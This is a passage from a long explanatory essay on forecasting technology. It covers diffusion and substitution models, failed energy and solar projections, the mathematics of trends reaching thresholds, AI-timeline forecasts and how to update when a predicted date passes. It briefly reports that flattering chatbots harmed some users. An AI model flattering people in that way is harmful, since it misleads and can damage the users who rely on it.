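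Van den Bulte and Lilien tested whether the parameters drifted because the Bass model was wrong for these products. They simulated sales that followed the model exactly, apart from random noise, and fitted the model to the simulated data. The parameters drifted by about the same amounts, so the main cause was that a short stretch of curve doesn't contain enough information to estimate three parameters at once. In six innovations, using more flexible models with additional free parameters made the drift larger. A follow-up, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the parameters can also drift in the opposite direction, depending on how lopsided the curve is, so forecasters can't apply a standard correction.

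In conditions typical of marketing, Van den Bulte and Lilien found that fitted models can underestimate the ceiling m and the coefficient p by 20% and overestimate q by 30%. If all three errors occur together for a product with the usual average values, the estimates are p = 0.024 and q = 0.494, and the predicted peak comes after 5.8 years instead of 6.2, an error of about four months. The ceiling, however, is a fifth too low, so the forecast leaves out one in five eventual buyers. In this example the forecast is more accurate about when people will buy than about whether they will, contrary to the usual saying. The example somewhat understates the error in the date, because estimates are least reliable when the data stop before the peak, which is the only time a forecast of the peak is useful.

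### Before the curve starts

All of this concerns products that are already spreading. Many products sell very little for years before sales suddenly climb, a point researchers call takeoff. Muller and Peres explain why the Bass model does not help predict when takeoff will happen. The model assumes that imitation begins at launch and that every potential buyer is in contact with every other, which makes the period of slow early sales short. In reality that period is often long, so two products with similar values of p and q can take off many years apart.

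Muller and Peres describe a study of 12 product categories that they carried out with the marketing scholar Stefan Stremersch. Later generations of a technology took off sooner because of the passage of time, not the change of generation, and growth after takeoff was no faster. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, studied the time between a product's development and its launch. A longer wait was associated with a lower p and a later sales peak, and adding this wait to a forecasting model significantly improved forecasts made early in a product's life. A long wait before launch is therefore modest evidence that sales will peak later.

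Some products never take off. Promoters of improved cookstoves, for example, made optimistic projections, but many households never adopted the stoves. Researchers can't fit a curve to a product without a sales history, so published averages of p and q come mostly from products that succeeded. A forecast based on these averages estimates when a product will spread, assuming it does, and leaves out the chance that it won't.

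### The Fisher–Pry model

A technical note on the Bass model, *The Bass Model*, limits its use to innovations with no close competitors on the market. Most important technologies replace something. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed a model for this case. Let f be the new technology's share of the market and 1 − f the old one's. Fisher and Pry assumed that the new share grows at a rate proportional to the amount of the old technology still left to replace. The result is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, and a little algebra turns it into a straight line:

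ln(f / (1 − f)) = r(t − t₀)

The quantity on the left is the logarithm of the ratio of the new technology's share to the old one's. It is zero when each has half the market. A forecaster can plot it for a few early years, draw a straight line through the points and read off the date of any later share. It is −2.2 at a 10% share and +2.2 at 90%, so going from one to the other takes 4.4/r years, or 22 years if r = 0.2.

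The straight line depends on the ceiling being 100%. Fisher and Pry assumed that a new technology that has taken a few percent of the market will go on to take all of it. In the formula F(t) = p × G(t), they set p, the whether forecast, to 1 at that point and used the data only to estimate G(t), the distribution of dates. This works well if substitutions that reach a few percent nearly always finish. If some of them stall, the model cannot predict it, because a technology that will stall at 20% and one that will take over completely look the same at 1%.

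Fisher and Pry's own cases, which include steel, paints and turpentine, fit their model very well. Pry later added the replacement of open-hearth and Bessemer furnaces by the basic oxygen furnace, which makes steel by blowing oxygen through molten iron. West German and American data for this change fall along the same line. These fits show that substitutions often follow the model once they are under way, but not that anyone could have predicted which ones would finish.

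The accuracy of the steel forecast also depends on which competitors are counted. The forecast was right about the direction, ceiling and rough date for the basic oxygen furnace's share relative to the two older processes. However, the comparison left out electric furnaces, which now make most American steel. The basic oxygen furnace's share of all steel moved in the predicted direction for a while but never came near 100%.

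### The world's energy, predicted in 1979

The most ambitious test of the model concerned the world's energy supply. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) treated wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market and fitted the model to about 300 examples, from whole countries to single electricity systems.

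With more than two competitors, Marchetti and Nakicenovic had to drop the rule that each newcomer eventually reaches 100%. In their model, each energy source grows logistically, levels off, and then declines logistically as newer ones arrive. Only one source levels off at a time, and its share is whatever the others leave, so the model calculates its ceiling. In the world data, no source had passed 60 to 70% before a successor overtook it. The model can calculate ceilings only for sources already on the market, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic warned that it could not predict the arrival of new ones.

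The pattern was slow and very regular. A new energy source took about 100 years to go from 1% to 50% of the world market, and wars and depressions barely affected the shares. They wrote that it was as though the system had "a schedule, a will, and a clock". When they fitted the curves to data from 1900 to 1920 alone and extended them to 1970, the largest error, for natural gas, was about 7 percentage points after 50 years. However, they had already seen the whole record when they settled on the model's rules, so this wasn't quite a forecast of unknown data.

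Their real forecast went much worse. Devezas, LePoire and colleagues (2008), in *Energy scenarios*, compared it with the shares at the end of the century:

| Source | Predicted share | Actual share | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 52% | about 25% | Direction right, but growth stalled at half the predicted share |
| Oil | 25% | about 37% | Direction right, but the decline stalled |
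| Coal | 10% | about 25% | Almost no phase-out |

The shares hardly moved from the mid-1980s. If the substitutions had only been late, they should have at least partly caught up by now, but they haven't. The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) that coal, oil and gas use all reached record highs in 2024. Since 2019 demand for coal has grown 50% faster than demand for gas. Record use is compatible with a falling share, but coal's faster growth counts against the forecast that gas would replace it. The forecast seems to have been wrong about how far gas's share would rise and coal's would fall, more than about when.

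The forecast for nuclear power failed differently. In 1979 nuclear power had too short a history to fit a curve, so Marchetti and Nakicenovic guessed its growth from construction plans and chose a cautious 6% of world energy for 2000. Nuclear power did reach roughly that share, but it then declined instead of climbing for decades as they had forecast. Someone who checked the forecast only against the year 2000 would have judged both the event and the date correct and missed that the trend was about to turn. Nuclear power is also a counterexample to the rule that a technology with a few percent of the market goes on to take it over, but later modelers kept the rule. International Futures' *Energy Forecasts* describes a 1996 logistic model in which nuclear power, oil and gas each supply about 30% of the world's energy by 2050, even after the modelers reduced nuclear power's assumed competitiveness.

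The forecasts for single countries were bolder. Marchetti and Nakicenovic's curves showed oil virtually disappearing from West Germany's energy supply by 2000, but oil was still Germany's largest source of energy that year. They also expected nuclear power to replace coal as the leading source of West German electricity. Nuclear power grew for a time, but Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, so this forecast was eventually wrong even about the direction of change.

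### Smil's critique and a defense

The energy scholar Vaclav Smil argued that Marchetti was wrong to think that nobody could influence the system. Devezas and colleagues report Smil's view that many forces began to reshape the energy supply after 1973, including coal's worldwide comeback, nuclear power's troubles, the collapse of the Soviet Union and a more efficient China. Drawing on such cases, Smil advised forecasters to "abandon all detailed quantitative point forecasts", as quoted in *Energy Futures*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

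This critique is strong against the 1979 forecast, but it doesn't explain why the same curves had worked through two world wars and the Great Depression. Perhaps the earlier shocks affected every fuel at once and left their shares unchanged, while the changes after 1973 favored some fuels over others. Marchetti and Nakicenovic had considered the 1973 oil price rises and, reasonably given their data, thought them too small to change substitution rates, because similar price changes in the past had not done so.

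Devezas and colleagues tried to rescue the model by pointing out that since the 1970s the world had also replaced fuel with efficiency. Economic output per unit of energy rose by about 45% worldwide between 1970 and 2000. They counted the energy saved as a competitor with its own market share, merged oil and gas into a single source, and found that the logistic pattern still appeared.

The efficiency gains are real, and the original model arguably should have included them, but Devezas and colleagues chose this new competitor after the old forecast had failed. If a modeler can always add a competitor or merge two of them, no set of energy shares can count as evidence against the model. Their projection after 2020 also needed an unspecified new energy source to grow at the historical rate. The remaining claim, that some new source will replace an old one, is close to a forecast of direction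 alone. A government in 1979 could not have used it to decide whether to build gas pipelines or coal plants.

### Solar power arrived early

In the energy forecasts discussed so far, change came more slowly than predicted or not at all, but solar power spread faster than predicted. Marchetti and Nakicenovic expected solar energy to play a negligible role for 50 years, because new sources take so long to spread. In 2008, Devezas and colleagues still thought it was very optimistic for an illustrative curve in the 1979 report to show solar or fusion power starting to grow around 2000.

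The best-documented case is the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report that governments use widely. In 2015, its scenario for existing and planned policies put world solar capacity at 1,405 gigawatts (GW) in 2050. Capacity had already passed that level by 2023, 27 years early, when it reached 1,610 GW (Evans and Viisainen, 2024, *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*). The 2024 edition put 2050 capacity at more than 16,000 GW, about eleven times the figure in the 2015 edition.

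Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* discusses a well-known chart by Auke Hoekstra that compares successive IEA outlooks with actual installations. Each edition started from the latest figure and held annual installations roughly constant. Installations then grew, so the next edition started higher and again held them roughly constant. Annual additions to a logistic curve are roughly constant only around its midpoint, so these projections in effect put solar power about halfway to its ceiling when it supplied around 1% of the world's electricity. Van den Bulte and Lilien found a similar pattern in sales data, where the estimated ceiling was repeatedly close to the latest observation, although the IEA wasn't fitting a Bass curve.

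The IEA says its scenarios are not forecasts, since each one shows what would follow from certain policies. This is a fair defense of the 2015 figure, which predates the Paris climate agreement, but a weaker defense of the IEA's whole record. The IEA also publishes actual forecasts, and its renewables forecast grew 76% in two years, which it attributed partly to new policies (Gabbatiss, 2022). Commercial forecasters had no reason to hold policy fixed, but their solar forecasts were also too low. According to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie predicted in 2019 that annual installations would level off at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. The industry installed about 135 GW in 2020 and nearly 600 GW in 2024.

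Lopez, Keiner and Breyer of LUT University in Finland examined every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 and write in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Total demand changes slowly, with no ceiling in sight and no takeoff to date. Solar power was harder to forecast because it was a young technology on the steep part of its growth curve, where small errors in the growth rate compound.

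In the scenarios designed to meet climate goals, the same outlooks had nuclear power growing faster than it did. Those scenarios show what the goals would require, so the slow growth is partly a failure of policy rather than forecasting. Pielke, in *Hits and Misses*, a commentary on the LUT study, suggests that the IEA may have been "not wrong, just too early" about nuclear power. He may be right, but nobody can check this until someone sets a distant date by which the growth must have happened.

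The IEA correctly forecast the direction of change for solar power, but its date was decades too late. This is one of the clearer examples of the saying, though people usually quote it about forecasts that predicted change too early.

### Where is solar power's ceiling now?

The ceiling problem remains even with 3,000 GW of solar installed. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports that the annual market grew by 85% in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. SolarPower Europe's *Global Solar Market hits new record of 664 GW installation in 2025* (2026) forecasts an 8% fall in 2026, the first in more than 20 years, mainly because of policy changes in China. The industry group also cites crowded grids and a shortage of storage, and expects growth to resume in 2027.

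The ceiling these figures imply depends on the curve used. On a logistic curve, annual additions peak when the total is halfway to the ceiling, so if 2025 was the peak, the ceiling is about 6,000 GW, enough for roughly a fifth of the world's present electricity demand. The Gompertz curve, another S-shaped curve that forecasters use, grows fastest at 37% of its ceiling, which would then be about 8,000 GW. But a dip that comes mostly from one country's policy is weak evidence of a peak, and SolarPower Europe itself expects 6,600 GW as early as 2030. LUT's researchers, who model an energy system that runs largely on solar power, arrive at 63,400 GW.

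Solar power supplied about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015 and about 9% in 2025. A Fisher–Pry line through those two points reaches 50% around 2035 and 90% around 2045, because the method allows no ceiling below 100%.

The IEA's 2024 scenario, as Evans and Viisainen describe it, has solar power overtaking coal as the world's largest source of electricity by 2033. This is easily possible if solar follows the Fisher–Pry line. If solar instead levels off at a fifth of demand, it can overtake coal only if coal's share falls far below its present level of about a third, and solar may never become the largest source. Even with a technology this far along, people who seem to disagree about the date are partly disagreeing about whether the event will happen.

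## Why are dates harder to forecast than directions?

Diffusion curves describe technologies that are already spreading. AGI doesn't exist yet, so many forecasters extend a trend, such as the growth of computing power, until it reaches a level they think is enough for AGI. They need only the trend's sign to forecast its direction, but the date also depends on how fast the trend moves, how far it has to go and whether anything interrupts it.

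### A trend that must reach a threshold

Suppose that the natural logarithm of some capability rises by m a year on average, with random yearly variation of standard deviation s, and that the event happens when the logarithm has risen by a. (Here m is a speed, not a ceiling.) If m is positive, the waiting time has

mean = a/m and variance = a × s²/m³

*Study of the PICOSEC-Micromegas Detector with Test Beam Data* (2020) uses the same formulas to describe electrons drifting through a gas. Suppose a = 3, a twentyfold improvement, and s = 0.3. With m = 0.3, about 35% growth a year, the wait averages 10 years with a standard deviation of about 3. With m = 0.1, about 10% growth a year, the average is 30 years and the standard deviation is about 16. The middle 80% of outcomes runs from about 6 to 14 years for the faster trend and from about 14 to 51 years for the slower one.

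A falling trend can reach the threshold through a lucky run of years, but it usually never does. *Exact calibration of structural models via time-change* (2026), on the mathematics of company defaults, gives the probability of ever reaching it, which in this notation is e^(2ma/s²) for negative m.

| Average yearly change (m) | Chance of ever reaching the threshold | Average wait, if it happens | Standard deviation |
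|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 10 years | 3 years |
| 0.1 | 100% | 30 years | 16 years |
| 0.01 | 100% | 300 years | 520 years |
| −0.01 | 51% | 300 years | 520 years |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 30 years | 16 years |

If the event happens, its waiting time has the same distribution for m = 0.1 as for m = −0.1. *First-passage time of a Brownian motion* (2023) gives a formula for the distribution of dates in which reversing the sign of m multiplies the probability of every date by the same constant. In F(t) = p × G(t), the two trends therefore have the same when forecast, G(t), and differ only in the whether forecast, p, which is 100% for 0.1 and about 0.1% for −0.1. For a strong trend, the sign of m determines whether the event happens but doesn't affect its timing, which depends on the size of m.

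Knowing the sign of a trend helps much less when the trend is nearly flat. A trend of 0.01 is certain to reach the threshold eventually, but it has only about a one in three chance of doing so within 75 years. For a trend of −0.01, that chance is about one in six. A forecaster would find it hard to say whether either trend will reach the threshold by 2100.

### Estimating the speed

Forecasters don't know m and have to estimate it from past data. With ten years of data and s = 0.3, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.095. If measured growth is 0.3 a year, the true trend is almost certainly upward, but its speed could easily be 0.2 or 0.4, which would make the average wait 15 or 7.5 years. Dates are harder to forecast than directions mainly because the sign of the trend can be clear long before its speed is. If measured growth is only 0.1 a year, even the sign is uncertain, with about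 a one in seven chance that the true trend is flat or falling, if all values of m seemed equally plausible beforehand.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how such errors grow. They took the cost records of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer, and pretended not to know the later years. They estimated each trend from six years of data, extended it by up to 20 years and compared the result with what happened. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. Their model predicts that the mean squared error in the logarithm of cost grows roughly in proportion to

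h + h²/n

where h is the number of years ahead and n is the number of yearly changes in the data, in this case five. The h comes from random shocks, which accumulate. The h²/n comes from misjudging the speed, and it grows faster because the forecaster repeats the same mistake every year. Misjudged speed accounts for half of the squared error after five years and four fifths of it after 20. The real errors grew at about the predicted rate but were about twice as large, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. Using up to 17 years of data reduced them.

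A date can be much harder to forecast than a direction, even with decades of data. "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" used 33 years of solar module prices to estimate about a 95% chance that modules would cost less in 2030 than in 2013. It also estimated when modules would become cheaper than a hypothetical rival that cost a third as much in 2013 and had no price trend. The central estimate was 2024, 11 years later. If the rival's price never changes, the paper's formula gives a 10% chance that solar is cheaper after five years, 78% after 20 years and 90% only after about 32. So although a fall in price was nearly certain, almost three decades separate the 10% and 90% points for the crossing date.

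Farmer and Lafond's test was easier than real forecasting in one respect. They began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop. Because the remaining technologies all became cheaper, the reported errors are mostly about how fast costs would fall.

Better methods may not help much. An experience curve predicts costs from the number of units manufacturers have made instead of the passage of time. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), its errors are similar in size to those of time trends and mostly have the same sign. When both methods miss in the same way, the likely cause is a change in the technology's progress that neither could have predicted.

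Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster tend to be more erratic. By their fit, a technology with m = 0.1 typically has s of about 0.1. The slow trend's standard deviation of 16 years assumes s = 0.3, and with typical noise it would be about five years. For most slow trends, misjudging the speed is therefore a larger problem than noise.

### Where is the threshold?

The threshold may also be unknown. If a forecaster can't tell whether an event needs a certain level of capability or ten times that level, the two possible dates are ln(10)/m years apart. That is almost eight years at m = 0.3 and 23 years at m = 0.1.

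Forecasts of AI that automates coding show why dates are harder to predict than directions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its original model relied on time horizons, a measure by the research organization METR of how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a human. The trend in time horizons is well documented, but the forecasters say they don't know how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. If none is, extending the trend can't give a date.

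They now prefer a measure with a clearer threshold, how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's central guesses are that engineers are now twice as fast, that the extra speed (the multiple minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a multiple of 20. The extra speed therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The full model's median threshold is a multiple of 32, which adds less than four months because the trend is so fast. Even if the required extra speed were wrong by a factor of ten, the date would move by only 17 months.

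The starting point, meaning how much AI speeds up work today, matters more. Anthropic staff estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as fast, which would bring the date forward to about 13 months away. A METR study measured a speedup of as little as 1.04 times, which would push the date back to about 44 months away. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. The 31-month gap comes entirely from uncertainty about how useful AI is today.

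Lifland gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. (The group's dates have since moved earlier.) Forecasts are often lopsided like Lifland's when the speed of progress is uncertain, because the wait is the remaining distance divided by that speed. If progress is twice as fast as expected, a ten-year wait shrinks by five years, but if it is half as fast, the wait grows by ten.

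The three forecasters found it encouraging that forecasts based on time horizons, coding speed and company revenue gave similar dates. However, they chose the thresholds and growth rates for all three methods, and they acknowledge that their existing views may have influenced those choices. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

### Causes outside the trend

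Investment and regulation can change the speed of a trend partway. Suppose a trend has to cover a distance of a = 3 at a speed of m = 0.3 a year. After five years it has covered half the distance, but then funding falls sharply and m drops to 0.1. The remaining half now takes 15 years instead of five. A two-year legal pause would delay the event by about two years. An indefinite ban might also only delay it, if a later government lifted the ban. If no government did, the ban would change the forecast of whether the event happens at all. The past trend gives almost no information about which of these will happen, because they depend on politics and finance.

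Lifland and his co-authors don't include deliberate delay in their dates, so readers have to allow for it themselves. Farmer and Lafond found that sudden changes of trend were not large or common enough to make their forecasts useless. This is somewhat reassuring, but their data cover products such as chemicals and household appliances, which governments had less reason to slow down than AI.

A technology that works may also have to wait for other things to change before it has much effect. In *Computer and Dynamo*, the economic historian Paul David compared the computer's disappointing early effect on productivity with that of the electric generator. According to the account of David's argument in *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*, on the blog Faster, Please!, the light bulb existed in 1879, but around 1900 only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than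 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

Factory design was the main obstacle to productivity gains from electricity. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through belts, so owners stacked the floors around it, according to an article on HNN, a history website. Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* says that replacing the engine with an electric motor changed little. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the factory. This was around 1920, about when motors first supplied half of factory power and some 40 years after the first power stations. The gains from steam were also slow. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited by the IMF (2025), found that they came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small part of the economy.

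These lags make dates hard to forecast even for someone who understands the technology perfectly. A perfect forecast of the efficiency of electric motors would not have been enough to predict when factory owners would rebuild. The 5% share in 1900 was also not enough to tell whether motors were at an early stage of adoption or near a low limit. But economists chose steam and electricity as examples because both eventually transformed the economy, so the examples are weak evidence of how often a slow start leads to a large effect.

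### Will AI spread as slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow this pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish four stages in which AI methods are invented, products are developed, people decide to adopt them, and their use spreads through the economy. They say each stage has its own speed limits, and they expect AI's transformative effects to take decades.

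*AI as Normal Technology* forecasts AI's effects, not its capabilities. In their newsletter of the same name, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly, so neither a breakthrough nor a disappointing new model should change anyone's view of their argument. They also distinguish deployment, which means making a capability available, from diffusion. An AI company can deploy a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion is slower because people take much longer to change how they work. In September 2025, they reported that almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models were released, under 1% of its users had used them on any given day.

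That example also shows how quickly some lags can disappear. By their own account, use of the thinking models rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. The only obstacle had been having to choose a model, so users didn't need to reorganize anything.

Their critics make a more general version of this point, that AI could do some of the work that causes the delay. An electric motor couldn't redesign a factory, but an AI system that writes software could connect itself to a company's databases and rewrite the old programs that stand in the way. AI that does research could also speed up AI development. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, treats this self-improvement as central to the disagreement.

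Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main bottlenecks lie outside AI systems, so better technical design can't remove them. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernizing are obvious. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who gives another reason for doubt: many earlier technologies also automated part of research, for example through better scientific instruments. Baily, Byrne and colleagues consider generative AI both a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and a tool for invention, like the microscope, but note that economies have historically taken a long time to absorb such technologies.

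The self-improvement argument seems strongest for office work and software, where most obstacles are informational, and weakest where change requires a new law, a license or a building. It also matters whether developers can improve AI mostly in the lab. In Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman contrasts *AI 2027*, in which an AI company can make most of its progress internally, with the view that AI needs feedback from real use. If it does, slow adoption would delay AI's capabilities as well as their effects.

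The evidence so far doesn't settle the dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan noted in May 2026 that economic growth had been average, US unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. This fits their view, but most people who expect AGI soon would also expect figures like these until shortly before it arrives. Harm could come before economic gains because, as they point out, an attacker who uses AI doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt it. A slow start would also be weak evidence of how large the change will eventually be. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that the effects of AI could arrive gradually and still be unlike those of any earlier technology.

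### Does Amara's law follow?

Amara's law is the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978, though Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, found that nobody is sure when he first said it. The computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider had already quoted a similar "modern maxim" in 1965, about what people can do in one year compared with five or ten.

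Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) attributes the law to two mistakes. Excited people forget the mundane obstacles that delay a technology's effects, and they overlook how those effects compound. Forgetting the obstacles makes forecasts too early. Someone who expected electric factories soon after 1881 would have been decades too early. Overlooking compounding makes forecasts too low. If a capability grows by 35% a year and a forecaster simply adds the first year's gain ten times, they will expect a 4.5-fold improvement instead of a twentyfold one. Because this mistake never makes a forecast too high, it explains only why people underestimate long-run effects.

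A long lag before a technology is widely used can lead people to overestimate its short-run effect and then underestimate its long-run effect. Someone who expected electric factories by 1890 and saw few of them in 1900 might well have concluded that electricity had little future in manufacturing. They would have first ignored the lag and then mistaken it for evidence that electricity had limited potential.

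Amara's law does not follow from the mathematics of trends, however. In Farmer and Lafond's model, progress is as likely to run ahead of the trend as behind it, at any horizon. In their tests, forecast errors showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, whereas Amara's law would suggest faster. But they had less data for long horizons and were testing a formula rather than people's expectations.

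Solar power doesn't fit the law either. The International Energy Agency's solar projections were too low in both the short run and the long run. Farmer and Lafond extended solar energy's growth of 42.5% a year and found that it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, though they stressed that this was only an extrapolation. Solar power's share was still under a tenth in 2025, so that date was much too early.

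Amara's law also assumes that the technology has a large long-run effect. People remember underestimating the internet, but nobody underestimated the long-run effect of mining with nuclear explosives, which Kahn and Wiener wrongly forecast. Because the law describes only technologies that succeeded, we can't use it to predict whether AI will be one of them. It also leaves the length of the short run undefined, whereas Licklider's version can at least be checked because it specifies one year and five or ten years.

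### When the direction is unclear

Some prices have no long-term direction to forecast. The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years. Other prices move in the opposite direction from forecasts. Farmer and Lafond report that US nuclear power became more expensive over the period they studied, while for several decades forecasts of its cost were too low by a factor of about three. Because costs were rising, a forecast of when nuclear power would become cheap would have been wrong about the direction as well as the date.

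Social effects are even harder to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. They also note that, as of 2025, the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted had not happened, while AI companions and the harm that flattering chatbots did to some users surprised most observers. A capability can usually be measured, and its developers all try to improve that measure. Its effect on an election also depends on how voters, campaigns and governments respond, and some of them will try to counter it.

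## When a predicted date passes, how far should confidence in the event fall?

When a forecast date passes and the event hasn't happened, the formula F(t) = p × G(t) usually implies that confidence in the event should fall, but not to zero. The size of the drop depends on how much of the probability in the when forecast now lies in the past. Critics tend to say instead that the event was never going to happen, and the forecaster tends to say that it is merely late.

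Before the deadline t, the event has a probability of p × G of happening in time, p × (1 − G) of happening later and 1 − p of never happening. Once t has passed without the event, only "later" and "never" remain, and together they had a probability of 1 − pG. The chance that the event will still happen is the share of this that belongs to "later":

p(1 − G) / (1 − pG)

Suppose p, the initial probability that the event ever happens, was 0.8. If the when forecast put half of its probability on dates that have now passed without the event, the chance that it will ever happen falls to 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If the forecast put nine tenths of its probability on those dates, the chance falls to 0.08/0.28, or 0.29.

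The calculation is simpler in odds, because a missed date multiplies the odds by 1 − G. If p is 0.8, the odds that the event will ever happen start at 4 to 1. They fall to 2 to 1 in the first case and 0.4 to 1 in the second.

| Share of the when forecast in the past | If p was 50% | If p was 80% | If p was 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 67% | 90% |
| Nine tenths | 9% | 29% | 66% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% | 16% |

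The same missed date should therefore lower some forecasters' confidence more than others'. Forecaster A gave 90% to "ever" but only 30% to "by 2050", so if 2050 passes without the event, A's whether forecast falls to 86%. Forecaster B gave 30% to both, so B's falls to zero. Only a forecaster who was already certain (p = 1) can leave the whether forecast unchanged after a missed date.

The forecast of when the event will happen should also move later, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. Someone who thinks an event will come within ten years, with every year equally likely, has a median of five years. After five years without the event, the median is 7.5 years from the start, so moving a date later is not in itself a sign of bad faith.

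### The hope function

Psychologists have tested whether people make this adjustment. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, asked students to imagine searching a desk for a letter. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put the letter in the desk, and it is equally likely to be in any of the eight drawers. The students judged how likely the letter was to be in the desk, and how likely it was to be in the next drawer, after opening drawers one by one and finding nothing.

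This is the same calculation, with the letter being in the desk standing for the event ever happening and each drawer standing for a year. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* solves it by adding two imaginary drawers for the letters that the assistant leaves elsewhere. All ten drawers are then equally likely to hold the letter, so after n empty drawers the chance that it is in the desk is (8 − n)/(10 − n). That chance falls from 80% to 78% after one empty drawer, 67% after four and 33% after seven, while the chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises from 10% to 11%, 17% and 33%.

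Someone waiting for AGI could likewise become less sure that it will ever come while becoming more inclined to expect it next year. But the chance of finding the item in the next drawer rises only because the drawers are equally likely and limited in number. A forecast of when AGI will arrive that has an early peak and a long tail, like Kokotajlo's, has no last possible year. After the peak has passed, the chance of arrival in the next year can fall along with the chance that AGI ever arrives.

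Of the 61 students, 35 sensed that the chance for the whole desk falls, but only 12 also saw that the chance for the next drawer rises. None got the numbers right. In two thirds of their answers, they held one probability fixed. Some kept the chance for the desk at 80% however many drawers were empty, while others kept each drawer at 10% and subtracted 10 points for every empty one, which gives 70%, 40% and 10% after one, four and seven drawers. These mistakes were about equally common, and both have counterparts in arguments about AI. Some believers never lose confidence, and some critics subtract all the probability given to the missed deadline. If a forecaster gave an 80% chance that the event would ever happen and a 40% chance that it would happen by the deadline, such a critic would cut the 80% to 40% when it should be 67%.

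Falk and colleagues then drew two locked drawers on the desk, and a third of a new group of 54 students solved the problem. Nobody in that group solved the equivalent problem about waiting for a late bus that might have stopped running. The bus problem is the closer parallel to AGI, since people are waiting for AGI rather than searching for it.

### The timing defense

Experts also adjust too little. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about 20 years. According to LeCompte's review, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock compared how far they changed their views after a wrong forecast with the change required by Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the updating formula. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, made 19% of the required change, while "foxes", who draw on many ideas and criticize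 their own, made 59%. If the formula required a fall from 80% to 29%, a typical hedgehog would stop at about 70% and a typical fox at about 50%.

Tetlock listed seven ways experts defended failed forecasts, including the claim that the forecast was right but the timing was off. Hedgehogs relied on such defenses more than foxes did. To check whether the defenses were fair, Tetlock gave partial credit for claimed near misses. This helped the hedgehogs, but only an implausibly large amount of credit would have raised their accuracy to the foxes' level. Experts also tended not to allow their rivals the same excuse.

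When a predicted date passes, a forecaster can fairly say that only the timing was wrong if the original forecast was broad. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts, quotes the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who said in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". If those years were equally likely, less than a tenth of the range has passed since then, and 80% confidence that AI would arrive at all should have fallen only to 78%. The range is so wide that the passing years barely count against the forecast, but that also makes it almost useless for planning.

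The defense is also legitimate if other new evidence has arrived, because the formula accounts only for the event's absence. Suppose that nine tenths of the probability in the when forecast has passed and the odds have fallen to 0.4 to 1. If the forecaster has also seen progress that is ten times as likely if the event is coming as if it is not, the odds rise tenfold to 4 to 1, and the whether forecast returns to 80%.

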